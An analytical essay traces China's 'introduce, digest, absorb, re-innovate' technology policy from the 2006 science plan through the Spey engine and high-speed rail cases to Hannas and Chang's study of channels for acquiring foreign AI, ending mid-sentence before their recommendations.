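# China's "introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate" policy and foreign AI technology

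## What the policy says and where it came from

"Introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate" is the usual English translation of 引进消化吸收再创新 (*yinjin, xiaohua, xishou, zai chuangxin*), a phrase in Chinese science policy. It describes how a country can catch up in a technology where it lags by bringing in the foreign version, understanding it, mastering its production, and then building an improved domestic one. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote the phrase into the national science plan of 2006, and some analysts writing in English shorten it to IDAR. The drafters wanted to end a costly habit of buying foreign machines and learning little from them. Many foreign technology companies saw the policy as a plan to take their technology, and by 2018 the US government had formally accused China of forcing American firms to hand over technology. In 2019 two analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei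 Chang, applied this kind of analysis to artificial intelligence.

A water pump can illustrate the four steps. A Chinese factory *introduces* a better pump when it buys a few from a German maker, perhaps with a licence, the drawings and a few weeks of training. Its engineers *digest* the pump when they take it apart, measure the clearances, test the alloy and work out why the impeller is curved as it is. The factory *absorbs* the pump when its own workers can make it on their own machines and the copies last as long as the originals. It *re-innovates* when its designers make a significant change, such as adding a seal that survives silty river water, and it sells the new pump under its own name.

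Digesting and absorbing are different achievements, though people often treat them as one. An engineer may know exactly why an impeller works but have no foundry that can cast one. A factory can also stall at the introduction stage and spend years assembling imported kits.

### The 2006 plan

In February 2006 China's State Council issued its *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要（2006━2020年）*, the Medium- and Long-Term Plan for Science and Technology Development. The plan has 11 priority sectors, 68 priority topics and 16 large national projects. Its first guideline is 自主创新, "indigenous innovation", which the State Council defined as strengthening original innovation, integrated innovation and "introduce-digest-absorb-re-innovate".

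The four steps are therefore one of three routes to a larger goal. For a pump maker, original innovation would mean inventing a new way to move water. Integrated innovation would mean combining an existing pump, motor and sensors into a new product. Re-innovation would start from somebody else's pump. In *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) rank re-innovation as the most advanced grade of imitation, above close copying and copying with modest new features, because the product can end up quite unlike its foreign source. They trace integrated innovation to companies such as Toyota and Sony, which ran research, design, production and sales as a single process. Of the three routes, they considered re-innovation the most relevant to China's needs at the time.

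The State Council said imported technology and equipment had done a lot for Chinese industry over more than two decades. It spelled out all four steps because, it warned, importing without digestion, absorption and re-innovation was bound to weaken the country's own research and widen the gap with the world's leaders. It added that in fields vital to the economy and national security, "real core technology cannot be bought". The two warnings are slightly at odds. If the most important technology is not for sale, a policy that begins with a purchase can only obtain less important technology, and the rest has to come from original work or from sources other than a willing seller.

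The plan's main targets for 2020 were to raise research spending above 2.5 percent of GDP and cut reliance on foreign technology to 30 percent or less, according to *China maps out plan for science development* (2006), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua. James McGregor's *China's Drive for 'Indigenous Innovation'*, a 2010 report on the policy for foreign business readers, cites estimates that put that reliance at about 60 percent in 2006.

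McGregor also quoted the definition of indigenous innovation in an English wording that changes its meaning. The Chinese sentence lists three things to strengthen. In the English version, China will strengthen one of them, original innovation, through the other two, "co-innovation and re-innovation" based on assimilated foreign technology. Chinese originality is therefore supposed to grow out of other people's technology. This much more provocative idea spread, and Tai Ming Cheung (2014) paraphrased the definition in the same way in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research*.

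### The July 2006 Opinions

A supplement whose title begins *Opinions on Encouraging Technology Importing and Innovation* followed on 14 July 2006, with working instructions for the four steps. Eight agencies signed it: the ministries of commerce, science and finance, the state planning commission, and the customs, tax, patent and foreign-exchange authorities. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes the Chinese text with an English translation.

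The agencies opened by reporting that China had signed nearly 80,000 contracts to import technology since 1979, worth more than $200 billion. The five years to 2005 accounted for 35,000 of those contracts, worth nearly $73 billion, or 36 percent of the total value. The policy therefore grew out of a large trade in purchased technology, which the agencies credited with raising the technical level of Chinese industry.

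The agencies wanted better technology purchases and more work to absorb each one. By 2010, licences for patents and proprietary know-how were to make up about half the value of all technology import contracts. Companies were to set aside more money for absorbing what they bought. The agencies were milder than the State Council had been about wasted purchases, asking only for limits on "repeated and blind import". They chose nine fields to support: electronics and communications, biotechnology, civil aviation and space, machine building, petrochemicals, clean power, new materials, energy saving, and environmental protection. The English translation on WIPO's site leaves out electronics and communications, the field closest to computing.

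The instruments were fairly ordinary ones for an industrial policy:

- State and commercial banks could lend for importing, absorbing and re-innovating, and a foreign-trade fund would add support.
- Tax officials would review how far to exempt the royalties that foreign firms earned by licensing technology to Chinese buyers.
- The government would help Chinese companies open laboratories abroad, and would encourage multinationals to open them in China.
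- Companies would get help in patenting their re-innovated technology at home and overseas.
- A catalogue of restricted imports would keep out technology that was obsolete, dirty or already mature in China.

In a more confrontational line, the agencies hoped to "break the technological monopoly of developed countries". They proposed to do this through exchange and cooperation with foreign governments, companies and other organisations, and none of the methods they listed requires theft.

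Cheung, who studies China's defence industry at the University of California San Diego, writes that in practice Chinese organisations have pursued the same strategy through both joint ventures and "illicit transfers and unauthorized reverse engineering". He is writing about weapons, where Western export restrictions close most lawful channels and so make covert ones more attractive. His account applies less well to industries where foreign firms are keen to sell.

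### Absorptive capacity

After buying technology, a firm or country needs what researchers on business and development call *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise, assimilate and use knowledge from outside. In 2002 the management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided this ability into two halves, and Cheung and his co-authors build on their scheme. *Potential* capacity consists of acquisition (finding and getting the knowledge) and assimilation (having routines to interpret and understand it). *Realised* capacity consists of transformation (combining the new knowledge with what the organisation already knew) and exploitation (turning the combination into products or new skills). An organisation can have plenty of potential capacity but very little realised capacity.

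Cheung matches these parts to the Chinese steps one for one. With the pump added, the match looks like this:

| Chinese step | Part of absorptive capacity | Half | At the pump factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce (引进) | Acquisition | Potential | Managers buy pumps, drawings and training |
| Digest (消化) | Assimilation | Potential | Engineers work out how and why the pump works |
| Absorb (吸收) | Transformation | Realised | Workers fit the design to their own machines and make it |
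| Re-innovate (再创新) | Exploitation | Realised | Designers improve the pump and the factory sells it |

The term "assimilation" can mislead because it corresponds to digesting in Zahra and George's work, but some writers on China, including Cheung and colleagues, use "assimilate" to translate the Chinese word for absorbing.

Zahra and George were writing about firms, so their scheme fits a whole state less closely, but it still helps identify the institutions that do each job. For digestion, Cheung points to a network that, by a 2006 count, had about 400 information centres and some 50,000 staff. They analyse foreign technical material, the vast majority of it from open sources. For absorption, he points to bodies such as the national engineering research centres, which are meant to turn digested technology into output. He saw re-innovation as the bottleneck because China lacked the precision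 manufacturing that advanced products need. His prime example of the strategy is the C919 airliner. In 2014, Chinese firms were mainly building its fuselage and other less demanding parts while Western companies supplied the engines and avionics, which suggests that China still had much of the aircraft's technology to absorb.

### Chinese failures and foreign precedents

Chinese planners' complaint about absorption rested on decades of experience. The Soviet Union transferred technology to China on a large scale in the 1950s, until the two governments fell out in 1960. Cheung and colleagues argue that from the 1950s to the 1990s China invested heavily in foreign technology but was bad at absorbing it. In Zahra and George's terms, it had good potential capacity but poor realised capacity. Chinese industry took nearly three decades to turn the Spey, a British jet engine, into a domestic product.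 As late as 2007, Long Guoqiang, a researcher at a State Council think tank, complained that China stressed importing technology and neglected absorbing it. The Tsinghua University economist Hu Angang dates the real improvement to the years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

A scandal in the plan's first months showed that a researcher could win government funding by relabelling foreign technology, without digesting, absorbing or re-innovating it. In 2003, a Shanghai professor, Chen Jin, unveiled a supposedly home-grown "China Chip" and attracted a great deal of government money. According to McGregor, disgruntled employees then alleged that workers in Chen's laboratory had scratched the Motorola trademark off a chip and replaced it with the name Hanxin. Government investigators confirmed the allegations in May 2006.

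Other latecomers had done much better. France and Prussia imported British machinery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and reverse engineered it. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, Japanese and South Korean firms signed "know-how" contracts, which gave them blueprints, staff exchanges and access to foreign manufacturing methods. Cheung and colleagues think Japanese and Korean engineers became good at reverse engineering through these contracts, and that both countries strongly influenced Chinese planners.

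They list the Soviet Union as an influence alongside Japan and South Korea. Soviet planners paired domestic development with industrial espionage for as long as the state existed. In 1985 the CIA, working from classified Soviet documents, judged that Western documents and hardware had benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s. It estimated that stolen technology cut up to two years from projects at an advanced stage and up to five years from those at an earlier one. These estimates come from an adversary, but they show why a government might consider espionage worthwhile even when it has capable engineers.

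Reverse engineering is not a crime in most settings. Cheung and colleagues describe it as a widely accepted international practice as long as the engineers obtained the product legitimately. Patents may still block sales of the copy, but firms everywhere take apart products they have bought. In defence, export controls keep the product itself out of reach, so a state that wants it must develop it alone, obtain it by subterfuge, or try both. Most of the legal and moral argument about the four steps is therefore about the first, introduction, and whether the owner agreed to part with the technology and under what pressure.

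### How the phrase became an accusation

McGregor, a senior counselor at the consultancy APCO Worldwide, reported in 2010 that many international technology companies considered the 2006 plan "a blueprint for technology theft on a scale the world has never seen". Much of the evidence in his report, however, concerns the Chinese state's power as a customer and regulator rather than theft. In a November 2009 circular, the government promised preference in public purchasing to products whose intellectual property belonged to a Chinese company and whose trademark was first registered in China. Hardly any multinational could qualify. Shanghai's catalogue of preferred products had 258 entries, two of them from manufacturers with foreign investment. Under an earlier rule, from December 2007, officials who did buy imports were to favour suppliers that offered technology transfer and training.

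Under rules like these, foreign firms must trade technology for sales or risk losing one of their largest markets. According to McGregor, Chinese officials believed they had agreed to exchange market access for know-how, and that foreign companies had taken the access but held back their best technology. The companies regarded open markets as normal and did not think they owed anyone their designs. Many had also seen joint-venture partners become competitors once they had what they needed.

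The dispute became an official US case in August 2017, when the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington act against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. USTR published its findings on 22 March 2018. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, USTR found that Chinese authorities used joint-venture requirements, investment restrictions, administrative reviews and licensing to force or pressure American companies into transferring technology. USTR put the damage at $50 billion a year or more. South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more* also lists predatory acquisitions, cyberattacks and espionage among the main allegations.

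The charge about joint ventures fits the four-step policy most closely. A company that needs a local partner and an official's approval to enter a market is in a weak position when the partner asks for its designs. Even if it signs a valid contract, its consent is not fully free. Espionage involves no consent at all, so calling both "theft" hides a difference that matters for any remedy. The $50 billion figure is one party's estimate in a trade dispute, so it is better evidence of how seriously Washington took the matter than of the exact loss.

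China's Ministry of Commerce expressed "strong dissatisfaction" when the investigation opened and called the inquiry "irresponsible" and "not objective". After the findings, Beijing protested again and challenged the use of Section 301 at World Trade Organization meetings. It objected to the inquiry's fairness and forum but left the specific claims about licences and joint ventures largely unanswered. The objection to the forum has some force, since USTR was acting as investigator and judge in its own country's complaint. Craig Allen, president of the US-China Business Council, explained the US position by saying that USTR did not think WTO rules covered such practices well enough.

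### From re-innovation to self-reliance

Chinese planners had begun to change their emphasis before the findings came out. In 2016 the government and the Communist Party issued a national strategy for innovation-driven development, which aimed to make China a world power in science and technology by 2050. In Huanqiu's official explainer, *强化原始创新 增强源头供给* ("Strengthen original innovation, increase supply at the source"), Zhai Lixin, a science official who helped to draft the strategy, described it as continuous with earlier documents, including the 2006 plan. Cheung and colleagues see a larger change, an effort under Xi Jinping to shift from re-innovation to original domestic work.

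The wording had changed further by March 2026, when the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) was published. Its part on science is titled "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance" and opens with a chapter on original innovation and breakthroughs in core technologies. "Indigenous innovation" remains a general aim, but the four-step phrase does not appear in the running text of the chapters on industry, science and digital technology. The outline calls for "extraordinary measures" to secure decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. For AI, it calls for faster progress on basic theory and core technology, and closer coordination between models, chips, cloud computing and applications.

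Importing technology is still part of the policy. In the chapter on trade, the planners commit to revising the catalogue of technologies whose import the state encourages and to bringing in more of the advanced equipment that China urgently needs. They also want to open more research programmes to foreign scientists.

Two compatible explanations for the new vocabulary seem plausible. The first is that China now does more research of its own, so it has less reason to make a slogan of reworking other people's. Research spending rose from about 1.3 percent of GDP in 2006 to 2.8 percent by the end of the previous five-year plan. The second is that planners fear losing foreign supply. They direct their core-technology effort at strategic fields and at weak links in China's supply chains, and relying on foreign sellers for chips, machine tools and basic software is risky because those sellers may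 stop selling. This fear probably influenced the choice of targets more than the growth in research did, and the State Council had already warned in 2006 about technology that money cannot buy.

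## Two earlier cases: the Spey jet engine and high-speed rail

China acquired the Spey engine and high-speed trains through contracts with foreign sellers, who also trained Chinese staff. Chinese engine makers took 28 years to get from a licence to a certified domestic version, while the train makers say that after about three years they were building faster models than the ones they had bought.

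### The Spey engine

The Spey Mk 202 was a 1960s Rolls-Royce jet engine that powered Britain's version of the F-4 Phantom fighter. By the early 1970s it was nearing the end of its service life, but it was still a generation ahead of anything Chinese factories could make, and the Xian Aero-Engine Company wanted it. Cheung and colleagues trace what happened over the next three decades.

The introduction step went smoothly. Under the 1975 licence, Xian bought advanced lathes, milling and broaching machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines. Six came as kits from Rolls-Royce, and Xian made the parts for the other four. Its managers planned to take a few samples apart, study them and then make copies on their own.

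Rolls-Royce sent technical experts to Xian to help, but the Chinese side kept them out of the production plant. Instead, Chinese engineers came to their hotels to ask them questions. The advisers were baffled and pointed out that a manufacturer masters an aircraft engine by producing it in series, which Xian had no plans to do.

Digestion partly worked, since Chinese engineers learned a good deal from the design that they could use in their own research. Absorption failed because Xian's workers had built too few engines to learn how to build them well.

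*Technological Innovation Policy in China* (Fu, Woo and Hou, 2016) distinguishes codified from tacit knowledge, which helps to explain why the samples were not enough. Codified knowledge is what people can write down in drawings, specifications and manuals. Tacit knowledge is what a skilled worker has picked up from experience and often cannot put into words, such as how to adjust a process when a batch of material is slightly off. It passes between people who work together, and even a clever learner needs time to acquire it.

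An engineer can measure a finished turbine blade and analyse its alloy, but cannot tell from it how many earlier blades the foundry scrapped or why. The hotel meetings had a similar weakness, because the advisers could answer only the questions their visitors knew to ask. Somebody walking through the plant might have noticed a mistake that nobody in Xian had thought to mention.

In 1980 China proposed jointly developing a new version of the Spey. Rolls-Royce declined because it saw no commercial prospects in upgrading an obsolete engine. Progress was slow for another decade and a half before the Chinese authorities tried a closer relationship. In 1996 Xian and Rolls-Royce opened a joint factory for civilian engine components, including nozzle guide vanes and low-pressure turbine blades. In 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China 90 reconditioned Speys with spare parts for the JH-7 combat aircraft, and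 it reportedly agreed to production under licence. China certified its own version, the WS-9 Qinling II, in 2003 and began serial production in the late 2000s, when the Spey design was some forty years old.

Reliance on samples was part of the trouble, but Cheung and colleagues think the main cause may have been a lack of high-level support. Nuclear weapons and missiles took priority for resources in the 1960s and 1970s, the Cultural Revolution disrupted the factories, and military budgets fell sharply in the 1980s. The engine industry was also very short of money. Over 20 years, China spent 150 million yuan developing the WP-6, the main engine of two of its military jets. That was about 5 percent of the cost of a comparable Western programme.

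Trained people were scarce too, partly because the break with Moscow in 1960 had cut short the training of Chinese specialists in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. As late as 2010, the Chinese Academy of Engineering had five aero-engine experts, most of them retired. A longer production run would probably have taught Xian more, but it seems unlikely that it would have closed the gap alone.

From the late 1990s, Chinese planners changed their approach. They bought large numbers of finished Russian engines for immediate use while negotiating for licensed production and joint development. Russia also agreed to build a plant where Chinese staff could repair and maintain the AL-31 engine.

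### Buying the high-speed train

China's railway engineers had first tried to build a fast train at home, after studying one that the Ministry of Railways had leased from the Swedish firm ADTranz. *Heading Off Track*, a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank that strongly opposes China's rail policy, describes the attempts. Chinese manufacturers built eight Blue Arrow trains in 2000 and then the more ambitious China Star, which reached 321 km/h in a trial. But its bearings overheated at top speed, and it needed repairs more often than international standards allowed. The ministry called the train's core technology "immature".

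In 2003 the railways minister, Liu Zhijun, decided to trade access to the Chinese market for foreign technology. The first tender, for trains running at 200 km/h, opened on 17 June 2004. *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014) sets out its terms. Foreign companies had to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before they could bid, and they had to hand over key technology in full. The finished trains would carry a Chinese trademark. The State Council also wanted later improvements to the technology, and the Chinese firms had to become able to work without their foreign partners.

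Four foreign suppliers won orders in 2004 and 2005. Their Chinese partners belonged to two state-owned groups, CSR and CNR, which merged in 2015 to form CRRC.

| Supplier | Original design | Chinese name | Chinese manufacturer | Trains ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardier (Canada) | Regina | CRH1A | Sifang (CSR) | 40 |
| Kawasaki and partners (Japan) | E2 Shinkansen | CRH2A | Qingdao Sifang (CSR) | 60 |
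| Alstom (France) | New Pendolino | CRH5 | Changchun (CNR) | 60 |
| Siemens (Germany) | ICE3 | CRH3C | Tangshan (CNR) | 60 |

Siemens's late entry shows how much power the ministry had as a buyer. In 2004, according to Chinese state media, Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train and €390 million for the technology, and left as many as 50 items in the tender unanswered. The ministry rejected the bid and bought from the other three. Siemens came back in 2005, cut its prices and agreed to a full technology transfer.

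Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo refused to sell their technology, and the chairman of Central Japan Railway later said his company had stayed out because the Chinese "wanted all the technology to be transferred for free". But each company knew that if it refused, a competitor would probably accept.

The contracts moved production to China in stages. Kawasaki delivered three finished trains and sent six more as kits for assembly in China. Qingdao Sifang then built the other 51 using the transferred technology. Kawasaki trained dozens of Sifang's engineers in Japan, and some of them later helped set up the Qingdao factory. ITIF reports that Alstom transferred 10 key technologies and more than 25,000 documents, trained over 500 staff and supplied hundreds of hours of expert advice a month. Alstom also helped its partner find and develop Chinese component makers, first for interior fittings and later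 for traction motors, brakes and gearboxes.

Alstom thus trained roughly as many people as Rolls-Royce had, but its trainees went home to a factory with dozens of trains to build.

### From the Shinkansen to a Chinese train

The Japanese line shows how long each of the four steps took. Kawasaki signed the contract in October 2004. Luo Bin, a senior engineer at Sifang, said the company had digested all the technology it needed by 2006. CSR's president said the first 350 km/h train was produced in December 2007. In 2008 CSR ended its cooperation with Kawasaki and began building three further versions of the CRH2 on its own. The CRH380A, which CSR presented as its own design, entered service in 2010, six years after the contract.

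These dates come mostly from people with an interest in making the process look quick, but output also suggests that it was. By 2010 the Qingdao factory was building more than two trains a week.

People involved disagreed about how much re-innovation had taken place. Luo said the CRH380A had "nothing at all to do with Shinkansen", but also said its design drew on technology Sifang had already digested. Some Kawasaki executives said most of the trains then running in China differed from the originals only in paint, interior trim and a more powerful propulsion system. Both sides had a commercial stake in the answer. Zhou Yimin, a former deputy director of the ministry's high-speed department, had less reason to side with the Japanese. He said in 2011 that the essential technology was foreign, and that the CRH380 trains ran faster by "eating into the safety tolerances" of the original designs.

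The early models therefore look like modified imports, but later ones are harder to trace to a single foreign design. China introduced a "Chinese-standard" train, the Fuxing, in 2016. In a 2025 account, Wang Jun, a chief scientist at CRRC, puts the latest Fuxing, the CR450, at 450 km/h in tests and 400 km/h in service.

Kawasaki also objected to exports, saying its contracts allowed China to use the technology only at home. Its former chairman threatened to sue if China broke that promise. The ministry replied that re-innovation had made the trains distinctively Chinese. ITIF found no reported case of a foreign company challenging the Chinese patent applications abroad, so no court appears to have settled how much a licensee must change a design before it can call the result its own.

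### Who lost, and who deserves the credit

ITIF argues that the policy harmed foreign innovators and slowed innovation worldwide. Foreign companies' share of the Chinese market clearly fell, from about 70 percent of $6.3 billion in 2002 to 15 to 20 percent of $23 billion in 2010. Their sales held roughly steady, at about $4.4 billion in 2002 and between $3.5 billion and $4.6 billion in 2010, so almost all the growth went to Chinese firms.

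The claim about innovation is much weaker. ITIF estimated that if CRRC had held 15 percent of the world market from 2015 to 2019 instead of about 70 percent, foreign companies would have earned more, spent another $1.06 billion on research and obtained 13 more American patents. If CRRC had held 40 percent, the increases would have been $561 million and 9 patents.

ITIF chose these market shares itself, and the calculation assumes that China would have bought just as many trains from foreign companies. It also leaves out anything that CRRC invented with the money. A difference of 9 to 13 patents over five years, across several large companies, is too small to show much about the pace of innovation in an industry.

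CRRC received 10 European rail patents between 2011 and 2017, while Alstom and Bombardier together received 139. CRRC may have been less inventive, or it may have seen little point in patenting in Europe because it had few customers there.

Others, most prominently the Peking University scholar Lu Feng, give most of the credit to China's existing engineering base. Xinmin Weekly (2026) makes a version of this argument, noting that China absorbed foreign train technology much faster than foreign car or aircraft technology, and that its train makers had not started from nothing. Despite its faults, the China Star strengthened the ministry's position in negotiations by giving it a fallback. The magazine also points to the state's control of the rail network, which meant that no foreign company could win the whole market and each had a reason to cooperate quickly.

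There is also evidence against this view. The ministry itself gave up on the China Star, and its spokesman, Zhang Shuguang, said that catching up alone might have taken more than a decade. Zhang was defending the decision to import, so he had a motive to play down domestic work. A heading in Wang's account about building high-speed trains "from zero" also seems to contradict the engineering-base argument. The company was new to this kind of train, but its engineers already had experience with trains. Wang had worked at Sifang since 1985, nearly two decades before the Japanese contract arrived.

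Senior railway figures tend to see a role for both imported technology and China's own innovation. Lu Chunfang (2015), then a deputy head of China Railway, credited original innovation, integrated innovation and the four-step policy. The engineer Fu Zhihuan (2021) wanted imports to serve an effort led by China.

The China Star's record suggests how the two explanations fit together. Chinese engineers could already build a very fast train, but not one that ran reliably every day, and they had no experience of producing such trains in quantity. The imports supplied much of what was missing, and the existing engineering base helps to explain why Sifang could use them so soon.

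### Imports and in-house research

If that explanation is right, purchased technology should raise productivity more in firms that also do research. Hu, Jefferson and Qian (2005), in *R&D and Technology Transfer*, tested this on a large dataset of China's large and medium-sized industrial enterprises. They estimated how a firm's own research, purchased technology and foreign investment contributed to productivity, both separately and in combination. Purchased technology, whether from Chinese or foreign sellers, contributed significantly more when the firm also did its own research. Better-managed firms may be good at both research and buying technology, so the result does not prove that adding in-house research would make a firm's purchases more productive, but it is consistent with the histories of the Spey engine and high-speed rail.

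National spending moved in the same direction. According to the official statistics in Fu and colleagues, spending on imported technology fell from 0.088 percent of GDP in 2006 to 0.076 percent in 2013. Within that total, spending on imported equipment fell from 0.033 to 0.004 percent of GDP, while direct purchases of technology rose from 0.054 to 0.071 percent. Fu and colleagues see the overall decline as a turn away from foreign knowledge, but the breakdown suggests a narrower change, with Chinese firms buying fewer machines and more know-how, much as the July 2006 Opinions had called for.

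Research spending grew much faster. In 2006 China spent about 16 yuan on research and development for every yuan it spent on importing technology, and by 2012 it spent about 33. Most of that research was unrelated to imports, so these ratios greatly overstate spending on absorption. Cheung and colleagues say only that absorption spending grew gradually from the 1990s and picked up in the early to mid-2000s.

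The research effort is easier to see in rail. In February 2008 the science and railways ministries agreed to develop trains for 350 km/h and above, secure Chinese intellectual property and export the results. Barrett puts the science ministry's investment at nearly 10 billion yuan and counts 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres among the participants. Between 2008 and 2010 the national science foundation also paid for 55 projects on high-speed rail, 33 of which aimed to absorb imported technology and develop replacements for it.

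### Why the train makers learned faster

The clearest difference between the two cases is volume. Xian made the parts for four engines, while Qingdao Sifang built 51 trains under its first contract alone. The next clearest is access to the supplier's engineers. Rolls-Royce's experts answered questions in hotels, but Kawasaki and Alstom helped their partners set up production and find component makers. Domestic research also differed, since rail had a national programme while the engine industry was short of resources.

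These advantages arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from two cases how much each one mattered. A jet engine may also be harder to copy than a train, and Xian dealt with one supplier, while the railways ministry could make four compete.

A large guaranteed buyer probably did the most to create the other conditions. Foreign companies agreed to teach because they were promised large orders, which also gave Chinese factories something to practise on. Having the state as a customer was not enough, since the Chinese state was the natural customer for the Spey too, and the original deal covered only ten engines. The railways ministry and its successor kept ordering for two decades, and Zhengzhou Daily (2026) reported that the high-speed network had passed 50,000 km by December 2025.

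Most high-speed lines lose money, and the national railway company owed 5.48 trillion yuan at the end of 2019, about 5.5 percent of China's GDP. That debt paid for track and stations as well as trains, so it doesn't measure the cost of learning the technology, but without the network manufacturers would have had far fewer trains to learn on.

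## Hannas and Chang on how China gains access to foreign AI

China obtained high-speed trains through a few large contracts, but foreign AI reaches the country through many small movements of people, papers and money. Researchers publish their work, take their knowledge to new jobs and sell shares in the companies that make AI. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, had spent years tracing such movements for other technologies before he and Huey-Meei Chang turned to AI in 2019.

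### The 2013 book

In *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi argued that the Chinese state runs an elaborate system for finding foreign technology, acquiring it by any available means and turning it into weapons and products. Hannas and Puglisi held senior US government posts at the time, and Mulvenon worked at a private company as an expert on Chinese computer networks.

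Much of the system Hannas and Chang described consists of reading publicly available material. China's national science library gave its users online access to about 11 million foreign patents and 1.8 million foreign conference papers. A 1991 Chinese manual on collecting defence technology, which its publisher sold to the public, advised readers to gather public material "a drop at a time" until the outline of a secret emerged.

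Arturo Munoz, who reviewed *Chinese Industrial Espionage* in 2015 for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, called it the most thorough account so far but thought its title misleading. A large part of the book covers overt channels such as corporate laboratories in China, student associations and conferences. Hannas and his co-authors had also stressed that little of the programme was secret. The title still matters because it is likely to make readers assume that a chapter on students is about spies.

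### Three classes of transfer

Hannas and Chang wrote *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They worked from Chinese-language open sources such as ministry notices, recruitment sites and company pages. They excluded espionage cases, saying any documented ones were "beyond the scope of this unclassified study". Before turning to AI, they sorted China's ways of acquiring technology into three classes.

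| Class | Meaning | Some of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Breaks no law of the country that the technology comes from | Buying technology, investing in companies, joint research, studying at US universities |
| Illegal | Breaks a law or a binding agreement | Espionage, computer intrusion, breach of contract, reverse engineering |
| Extralegal | Outsiders do not normally scrutinise it, so they cannot know whether it is legal | Technology transfer centres, parks for returning scholars, talent programmes, Sino-American professional associations |

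Reverse engineering is in the wrong row, or at least needs a qualification, since it is usually lawful.

A deeper problem with the extralegal class is that it depends on what an outsider can see. It includes both a transfer centre that licenses a patent at a fair price and one that passes on a stolen design. By Hannas and Chang's own definition, "extralegal" means only that they do not know whether a transfer is legal, though the word suggests a verdict between innocent and guilty.

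### Sixteen routes

Hannas and Chang then searched recent Chinese online postings and found AI activity in 16 kinds of channel. Six are institutions in China: universities, AI companies, government-sponsored laboratories, think tanks and professional groups, technology transfer centres, and innovation and returnee parks. Seven cross the border: overseas study, co-authored papers, Chinese research and investment abroad, foreign research and investment in China, AI conferences, exchange forums, and cooperation associations. The other three are official policy, government outreach offices and talent programmes.

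The list is broad enough to count China's own universities as a route to foreign AI, although much of what they do is ordinary teaching and research. Hannas and Chang's data on four of the routes, which cover the years up to 2019, better show what the method can establish.

In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. It called for faster "introduction of top AI talent" through special channels, existing talent programmes and "flexible introduction", which can mean bringing in an expert for a project or a consultation without a permanent move. It also supported overseas mergers, venture investments and research centres, and encouraged foreign AI companies to open laboratories in China. The July 2006 Opinions had already promised support for Chinese laboratories abroad and multinational ones at home, so these parts of the plan applied existing methods to AI.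 Hannas and Chang quote the passages about foreigners, but the plan also covered matters that have little to do with technology transfer, such as AI lessons in primary and secondary schools.

**Talent programmes** pay scientists abroad to move to China, visit, or keep their foreign job while sending information back. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, started in 2008, and Hannas and Chang say there were hundreds of others. The plan's organisers had recently stopped posting lists of selected scientists, so Hannas and Chang searched online for the programme's name and AI specialties, stopping at 100 examples. The people they found came overwhelmingly from the United States and were typically professors working on deep learning, robotics, blockchain or applied AI. Some held posts in both countries, and some had received money from both governments, including from the US Department of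 Defense.

A search like this mainly finds people who advertise their award. It shows that American AI professors took part, but not how many did or what any of them passed on.

**Returnee parks.** Overseas Chinese scholars can apply to these subsidised business parks to start a company around a technology acquired abroad. Applicants usually need a foreign degree at master's level or above and "independent intellectual property rights" to their technology, though Hannas and Chang could not tell how strictly these requirements were enforced. Official calls for applicants name the fields in demand. AI was listed eighth in a 2018 call and second in the 2019 one, behind advanced equipment manufacturing. Two lists are thin evidence of a trend, and the fields may not be listed by priority. But Hannas and Chang also found AI and related start-ups in parks in 22 places, from Beijing to Hohhot. In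 every case, they write, the intellectual property came from abroad or from having done research abroad. The second category is broad enough to include an engineer who earns a doctorate in California and invents something in Wuhan five years later.

From 2012 to mid-2017, Chinese investors made 641 investments, worth $19 billion, in American AI, robotics, and augmented and virtual reality, according to figures Hannas and Chang took from the market-analysis firm CB Insights. They do not say how large the stakes were or whether the investments came with access to code or staff. An investor with a board seat may learn much more about a company than a passive investor with a 2 percent stake, who may learn only what is in the annual report. These investments predate a 2018 law that widened the US government's power to review foreign investments, including some that give the investor no control.

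### The missing phrase

Hannas and Chang describe all this without using the phrase "introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate" in the text or the endnotes. They come closest when they mention Chinese articles on the need to "absorb" the world's intellectual products. The word for the first step, 引进, appears in the Chinese names of several programmes they cover, including those for "introducing foreign intellect". These programmes bring in people, whereas the July 2006 Opinions dealt mainly with contracts for machinery, patents and know-how.

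Most of the evidence also concerns the first step, introduction. Returnee parks and transfer centres are the closest to absorption and re-innovation, because they are meant to turn foreign technology into products, but Hannas and Chang do not report how many of the parks' AI companies have sold any. This omission is important because, as with the Spey engine, a smooth introduction does not ensure that the later steps succeed.

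Hannas and Chang explain why AI might be different. By their account, China first acquired components, then the technology for making them, and finally basic science. AI algorithms are abstract, so a country gains most by learning of new ideas early and has less need for physical access. A well-trained reader can digest a published algorithm in days, which nobody could do with a jet engine.

### What they concluded and recommended

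Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind AI transfers "are not illegal", but that many, possibly most, of the transfers were unmonitored and unknown outside China. They were confident about the channels but could not be as confident about what passed through them, because they defined a large class of channels as impossible to check.

They also thought China's reputation as a copycat overstated. China was combining foreign models with its own research, and they considered this mixture highly competitive. For the same reason they doubted that any combination of persuasion and penalties would make China stop. The system worked, and its leaders would find the alternative, a freer society, too risky. Their five recommendations to the US government were therefore mostly about living with it:

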